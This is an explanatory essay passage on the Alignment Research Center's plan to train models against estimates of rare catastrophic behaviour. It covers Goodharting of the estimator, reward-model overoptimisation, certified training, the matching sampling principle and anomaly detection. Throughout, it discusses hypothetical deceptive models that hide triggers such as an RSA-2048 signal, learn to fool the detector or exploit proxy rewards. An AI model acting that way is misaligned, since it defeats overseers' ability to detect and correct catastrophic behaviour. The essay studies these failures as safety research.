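David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has made the objection more fully. A developer could treat the estimate as a real probability, for instance in a safety case, or only as something to push down. The second use seems less demanding, and Matolcsi thinks it is promising as a better form of adversarial training, even with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But the estimate would still have to indicate catastrophe very reliably on the distributions that the attacker constructs, or training against it could lead to "dangerous Goodharting".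 For this use, the estimate can be harmlessly wrong by a constant factor, since that doesn't change the direction of its gradient, but it must not have errors that training can change by adjusting M's weights.

### When the estimate is too high

Ignoring correlations can also make the estimate too high. The commenter's example was a model that will invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but would never give real ones. An estimator that can't distinguish the two will overestimate the risk. Training will then discourage harmless fiction and make M less useful.

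False risks can also outweigh real ones in training. If Q consists of a false risk of 10⁻⁶ and a real one of 10⁻¹², removing the real risk would lower Q by only one part in a million. Gradient descent would act almost entirely on the false risk.

The training loop makes both kinds of error worse. The attacker looks for the distribution D with the highest estimate, which favours distributions whose risk the estimator overestimates. The developers then look for weights with the lowest estimate, which favours networks whose risk it underestimates. There is no reason for the two biases to cancel. The loop could run for many rounds, removing risks that were never there, and then stop at a network with a real risk that the estimator misses.

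### Accurate estimates can still miss the danger

Two further failures can occur even if Q equals P exactly. In the first, M learns to make catastrophic suggestions that the detector, C, doesn't flag. This can lower P, because P includes only the catastrophes that C flags. A better estimator wouldn't prevent this, because it would only estimate P more precisely.

If training against a monitor fails because the monitor isn't robust, another commenter asked Xu, wouldn't tail-risk training fail for the same reason? Xu agreed that C would have to be "reasonably robust", but thought that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. If C always had at least that chance, the true rate of catastrophe on D would be at most a million times the measured rate, so a measured risk of 10⁻¹⁸ would mean a true rate of at most 10⁻¹². But the estimator would have to be reliable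 at much smaller probabilities, and C would have to keep that minimum chance throughout training, which rewards M for finding the catastrophes that C is worst at catching.

The second failure concerns D. A deceptive model's tail risk on D comes from test inputs that it mistakes for real opportunities. If training makes the model more suspicious, it will make fewer such mistakes and its true risk on D will fall, but it may be just as willing as before to act when a real opportunity arrives.

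RSA-2048 is the extreme case. If D inserts a random 1,024-bit number into the input, the chance of inserting one of the two factors is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Matolcsi points out that even a perfect estimator would output only an extremely low probability. Training on that estimate would probably leave the model's plan intact, because the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

In a footnote to the 2025 post, the Alignment Research Center answers that the attacker must be able to describe distributions that nobody can sample from. The pseudo-input for RSA-2048 describes such a distribution, and the model's tail risk on it would be close to 1. Matolcsi doubts that attackers could do this in general. They would have to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and guess, without a single example, that the model might misbehave on it. The RSA signal is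 already known from a thought experiment, but a real deceptive model could choose a signal that nobody has thought of.

### Evidence from reward models

The best measurements of this kind of failure come from reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (now at ARC) measured what happens when that training goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy on its preferences, and optimised for the proxy's score.

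*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result in terms of K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score rose in proportion to √K and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this rise and fall occurred both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Selection alone was therefore enough to cause it, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

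Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave as many as 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true improvement grows roughly as

√min(log n, K),

where n is the number of comparisons. This fitted their results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%, for both best-of-n selection and direct adjustment of the model's probabilities. Once K exceeds about log n, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. More data raises the limit very slowly: to double it, a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a million.

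The results explain the common practice of limiting K, which measures how much the model's outputs change, but limiting K wouldn't protect a tail-risk estimate. In the example with three signals, the estimate fell a millionfold while the outputs stayed the same, so K was zero throughout. A reward model can't be exploited in this way because it scores only the answers.

A model's proxy score can rise steadily during training without any real improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that scores surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model kept increasing the surface features until it reached its token budget, the limit on how much it could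 write. This was a poor proxy, since its correlation with the true reward hovered around zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a good estimator would degrade.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, on validation tasks, reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score consistently beat those that only give an answer. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers used the reward models to train another model. Wu and Hilton ranked their estimators on fixed language models, which is like ranking reward models on validation tasks. The most accurate estimator in such a comparison may therefore not be the best one to train against.

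These experiments look reassuring because Gao, Schulman and Hilton could compute the gold score for any answer and see when it began to fall. A developer who could do the same could stop training at the peak. If tail-risk training followed the same curve, the early steps would reduce the real danger and only the later ones would exploit the estimator. But when P is too small to sample, the developer sees only Q, which keeps falling after P starts to rise, so the developer can't tell when to stop.

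The small training run by Wu and colleagues is the closest comparison in method, since it used one of ARC's own estimates. The steady bias of that estimate could in principle do far more damage than the random noise of sampling. Over 256 steps, independent random errors of equal size add up to about 16 times the error of a single step, while errors that always point the same way add up to 256 times. The student still learned nearly as efficiently as the one trained on samples, so in this case the bias wasn't large enough to stop it learning. But the loss in that run depends mainly on typical inputs and is easy to check by sampling. An error in a tail estimate can be many times larger than the risk itself, and a sample of typical inputs won't reveal it.

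## Can an estimator be built that training does not exploit?

Training exploits an estimator by pushing its error below zero, so one remedy is to train on an upper bound B on the true risk P, with B ≥ P whatever M's weights are. If training brings B down to 10⁻¹², the true risk is at most 10⁻¹², even if B fell partly because the bound became tighter.

### Guaranteed upper bounds

Researchers already train image classifiers on such bounds, under the name *certified training*. The danger there is a tiny change to an image, at most δ for each pixel, that makes the network mislabel it. Certified training computes a limit on the harm that any such change could do, and trains the network to lower that limit. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation* (IBP), carries a range for every value through the network:

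1. Give each pixel the range from δ below its value to δ above it.
2. At a layer with weight matrix W and offsets b, turn ranges with midpoints m and half-widths r into ranges with midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
3. At a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of each range.
4. At the output, compare the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. If the correct label still wins, no permitted change can fool the network.

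These worst-case scores then go into the usual training loss.

Like Xu's Gaussian method, IBP does not track how values depend on each other, but its errors can only make its ranges too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1 and a network subtracts one copy of x from another, IBP gives a range from −1 to 1, though the answer is always 0. These errors grow quickly. A random layer of width 256, with weights scaled to preserve the typical spread of independent inputs, makes each range about thirteen times wider.

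Training on tighter bounds can produce worse networks in practice. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same handwritten-digit network on different bounds. They could certify 86.8% of test images with IBP, the loosest bound, but only 70.2% with CROWN, a much tighter one. They proved that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse with a perfect optimiser. They attribute the worse results to the loss, which can jump or bend sharply under the tighter bounds as the weights change, giving gradient descent poor directions.

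*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. With one version of this method, certified accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.9% for a bound mathematically identical to CROWN, but fell from 91.2% to 90.5% for the looser IBP bound. A very accurate tail-risk estimator might likewise be a poor loss, even if training never exploited it.

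Certified training remains limited to small networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports some of the best results so far, on seven-layer networks. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, with δ at 1/255 of the brightness range, the network labelled 28.6% of images correctly and De Palma could certify 14.1%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that methods based on IBP have improved only marginally at larger δ since they were introduced. Both this paper and *CTBENCH* (2024) found that some of the apparent progress came from poor tuning of the older methods.

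The guarantee also has a price. De Palma compared a certified network with an adversarially trained one of the same design, on small colour photographs:

| Network | Correct on normal images | Correct under a strong attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified training | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

The certified column covers only the first 500 test images. The first network resisted most attacks, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. A developer who insists on proof has to accept a less accurate network.

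The leading methods no longer train on a valid bound. De Palma mixes the IBP bound with the result of an attack, which gives a better network but not a guarantee. A separate verifier provides the guarantee after training and takes up to 600 seconds per image.

For tail risk, a developer would need to bound a probability over all of D. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts a standard verification technique to such problems. The technique divides the inputs into regions, computes bounds for each, and splits any region where the bounds are inconclusive. The total probability of the regions not yet proved safe is an upper bound on P. To show that P is below 10⁻¹², the developer would have to prove M safe on all but a trillionth of D, and the proof would also have to cover the detector, C.

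Xu prefers best guesses because, as Xu told a commenter, ARC doesn't think formally verified estimates are tractable in general. Interval propagation gets worse with depth because, after a few layers, its ranges include activations that M will never produce. A best guess can ignore those activations, but it lacks the guarantee that a bound provides.

### An estimator that learns what training learns

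The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main hope is an estimator that learns about M as training shapes it. Neyman's 2025 post for ARC states a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, about how good such an estimator could be. If we treat C as part of M, the combined network, with weights θ, outputs 1 for a catastrophe. The estimator G receives θ, a context c, and an explanation π. The context is the part of the input that stays fixed for each question, and the explanation is a string, at most about as long as θ, that describes the network's structure. G estimates the network's average output over the rest of the input, x.

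The conjecture is that every network has an explanation with which G does at least as well as sampling. For any tolerance ε, G should take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error should satisfy

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. The question must vary with c because otherwise π could contain the answer.

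G must also be mechanistic, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Neyman's example is a network that outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs checked so far. Sampling would estimate its average output as 1. If a simple structural argument suggests an average of 0, and π adds no other information, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs. It counts the hundred known cases but doesn't extrapolate from them to the other inputs. By the same rule, a deceptive model couldn't get a low risk estimate just by behaving well on every test.

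An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so Neyman adds a "train and explain" version. For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into π in about the same time. The error bound then holds on average over seeds and contexts. Neyman imagines E running alongside gradient descent and adding to the explanation as training adds structure. If finding π takes as long as finding θ, the total compute is twice that of training alone.

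Training safely on the estimate would require an explainer that stays accurate when training uses its own output, and Neyman's statement of the principle doesn't guarantee one. Under the principle, a single G works for every training algorithm T, but the explainer E can depend on T. Suppose a developer has an explainer E₁ and trains M to lower the estimate that G produces with it. This is a new training algorithm, so the principle guarantees some explainer E₂ that makes G accurate on the resulting networks, but G may not be accurate with E₁. If the developer switches to training on the estimate from E₂, the training algorithm changes again. The developer could still use E₂ to check the finished network.

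Even if the average error is small, a few unusual networks could still have large errors, as with cumulant propagation. Neyman also expects accuracy only on questions that nobody has selected adversarially, but the attacker in the training loop selects D to make the estimate as high as possible.

Neyman does discuss a training algorithm that tries many random weights and keeps an unlucky set, whose average output is much larger than its structure suggests. No short argument would reveal this from the weights alone, but E tracks the search and can record in π that the weights are unlucky. An explainer might similarly record that training has been pushing the estimate down. G would still need information on how much of the fall came from the error.

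In a later post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer gives a reason from cryptography for watching the training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, an estimator that saw only the finished weights would fail, but an observer who had watched the structure form might still know what it was. Ordinary training does not obviously reward scrambling, but training against an estimator that reads the weights might. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

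### Why matching sampling isn't enough for rare events

Suppose the true risk is 10⁻¹² and the estimator has to match the accuracy of a million samples, so ε² is 10⁻⁶. An output that is 1 with probability 10⁻¹² has a variance of about 10⁻¹². The allowed squared error is the variance times ε², or about 10⁻¹⁸, which means an error of about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the risk. An estimator that always returned zero would be wrong by only 10⁻¹² and would pass easily.

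In general, an estimator that returns zero meets the standard whenever the risk is below about one divided by the number of samples, which is when sampling usually finds no failures. An estimator could therefore satisfy the matching sampling principle and still be useless as a loss.

Neyman answers that matching sampling is a minimum for every network, including those with no structure to explain. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random results and an estimator has time to check 512 of them, no explanation can predict the rest, so the estimator can beat sampling only slightly. But trained networks have a lot of structure, and Neyman expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained ones. The plan for rare catastrophes depends on this expectation, which isn't part of the principle.

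The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far beaten sampling mainly on random networks, and it expects trained ones to be much more difficult, according to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough even to match sampling on most of the larger models in its *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. One of these larger models has 432 parameters.

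Neyman's post describes partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work for these networks, because some choices of the second layer make the high-order cumulants more important than the low-order ones that the method tracks. Training against an estimator that uses this method could favour those choices. ARC proposes putting the missing information into the explanation, but by late 2025 it was still working out how to compute the final answer efficiently.

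### Catching outputs that look safe for the wrong reason

A perfect estimate of P still wouldn't help if M learned to fool C. To address this, ARC proposes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which aims to flag outputs that pass inspection for an unusual reason. Xu wrote in 2024 that an action may look benign because it is benign, or because M carefully chose it to look that way.

Neyman outlines the plan in a footnote. Developers would first make C so robust that M could fool it only by deliberately thinking about how. They would then build an explanation of why C normally returns 0 on the training distribution. An anomaly detector, A(x), would return 1 when C returns 0 for some other reason. M would train to minimise

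E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}], with x drawn from D,

and the attacker would choose D to maximise it. The maximum is 1 if C flags the output or if A flags the reason it passed. A model that fools C therefore gains nothing unless it also fools A.

But A is now part of the loss, so training will reward M for making an unusual reason look like the usual one. The plan also assumes that the usual reason is a good one, which is false if M already fools C regularly in training, because fooling C is then part of the normal behavior that the explanation covers. False alarms are another worry, and an ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed them among the most serious objections.

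Nobody can yet test the idea properly. Winer writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Some of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic. Matolcsi has more hope for anomaly detection than for low probability estimation, though as a source of useful techniques rather than a complete solution. Anomaly detection also avoids the RSA-2048 problem, since a detector could examine the real signal when it arrived, and nobody would have to include it in D.

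### Ensembles, early stopping and held-out checks

Developers could also accept that training will exploit the estimator and try to limit the damage. One option is to train the network to reduce the highest of several estimates. If five estimators each independently miss a particular danger one time in ten, all five will miss it only one time in 100,000. But estimators that share an assumption tend to fail together. In the example with one trigger and three signals, every method that multiplies the three frequencies gives the same wrong answer. Training would also favour networks on which all five estimates are too low.

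Another option is to make the estimate pessimistic. Multiplying every estimate by the same constant wouldn't change the direction of training, so the margin added to the estimate has to be larger where the estimator is less reliable, for instance where several estimators disagree. This again fails if the estimators all make the same mistake, and a large margin on harmless behaviour would make M less useful.

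Early stopping limits how long training can exploit the estimator's errors, but the training estimate can't show when to stop. A second estimator that training never uses might show this. If the training estimate falls a millionfold and the second falls only tenfold, the developer has reason to stop. The two estimators should rely on different assumptions. For example, a developer could train on an estimate from activation modelling and check it with importance sampling, which doesn't assume that the activations are independent. Importance sampling would still miss a trigger that no search can find.

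A held-out check also becomes less reliable the more it is used to make choices. Kaulen and colleagues measured this in certified training, where researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. They tried 300 settings per benchmark. On colour photographs, choosing settings by test results always gave better-looking trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness than choosing them on separate validation images. They conclude that earlier work had substantially overestimated performance. Some of the gap may reflect less training data, because the validation images were taken from the training set. Even so, choosing among a few hundred settings is very weak optimization compared with gradient descent. A developer who keeps retraining M until it passes the second estimator is training on that estimator too.

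De Palma's separate verifier is a stronger check than a second estimator's best guess about tail risk, because the verifier proves its result and training can't produce a false proof.

### Is a good enough estimate possible?

No efficient estimator is likely to be accurate for every network. Xu explains in a 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary, quickly computable function is at least NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general method. In Xu's example of a model triggered when its input satisfies a logical formula, even finding out whether such an input exists may be infeasible.

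Xu's standard is an estimate "good enough" to detect a model that deliberately causes catastrophes. In a collection of functions with N possible inputs, half might always output 0, while the other half output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest, with no fast way to tell which are which. The true averages are then 0 and 1/N. Xu considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate for all of them, although it is wrong for every one.

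This is acceptable only if training can't distinguish between the functions either. Xu argues that if training did select a dangerous function, some process using no more compute than training had the information needed to select it. An estimator that followed training could start by treating M as random and gradually incorporate the same information. Like Xu's case for ignoring accidental correlations, this argument is weaker when the estimate is the training target, because the explainer must then also detect when the estimate has fallen but the risk hasn't.

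Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, doubts that low probability estimation can work at all. If somebody gives ChatGPT ten random dictionary words, there is some probability that it will write at least a hundred words and end with "I want to kill you", but Matolcsi sees no way to add up all the unlikely routes to that ending. If the model can search the web as it writes, that probability also depends on what it finds.

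ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, or as good as what gradient descent "knows". After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what it means for gradient descent to "know" something. The model's own knowledge has a clearer meaning when a scheming model has estimated how likely its signal is to appear. But extracting that estimate from an unwilling model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC originally set out to solve.

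Matolcsi also points out that estimating the risk requires some facts about the world that are not in the network. For example, if a model misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, the risk depends on how often real prompts are all three. Winer would let the estimator learn such facts from samples, because gradient descent may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. That is reasonable for ordinary user prompts, but less so for prompts that another AI system wrote.

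After Matolcsi's criticism, ARC beat sampling on random networks. Those results address part of the criticism, but not yet the objection about trained language models.

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano thinks it very likely that every surprising computational result has an explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. ARC is also betting that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the result, and Christiano gives that less than even odds.

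Matolcsi would put the chance of success much lower than ARC does, so both consider failure the likely outcome. They disagree about whether the attempt is worth making. Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
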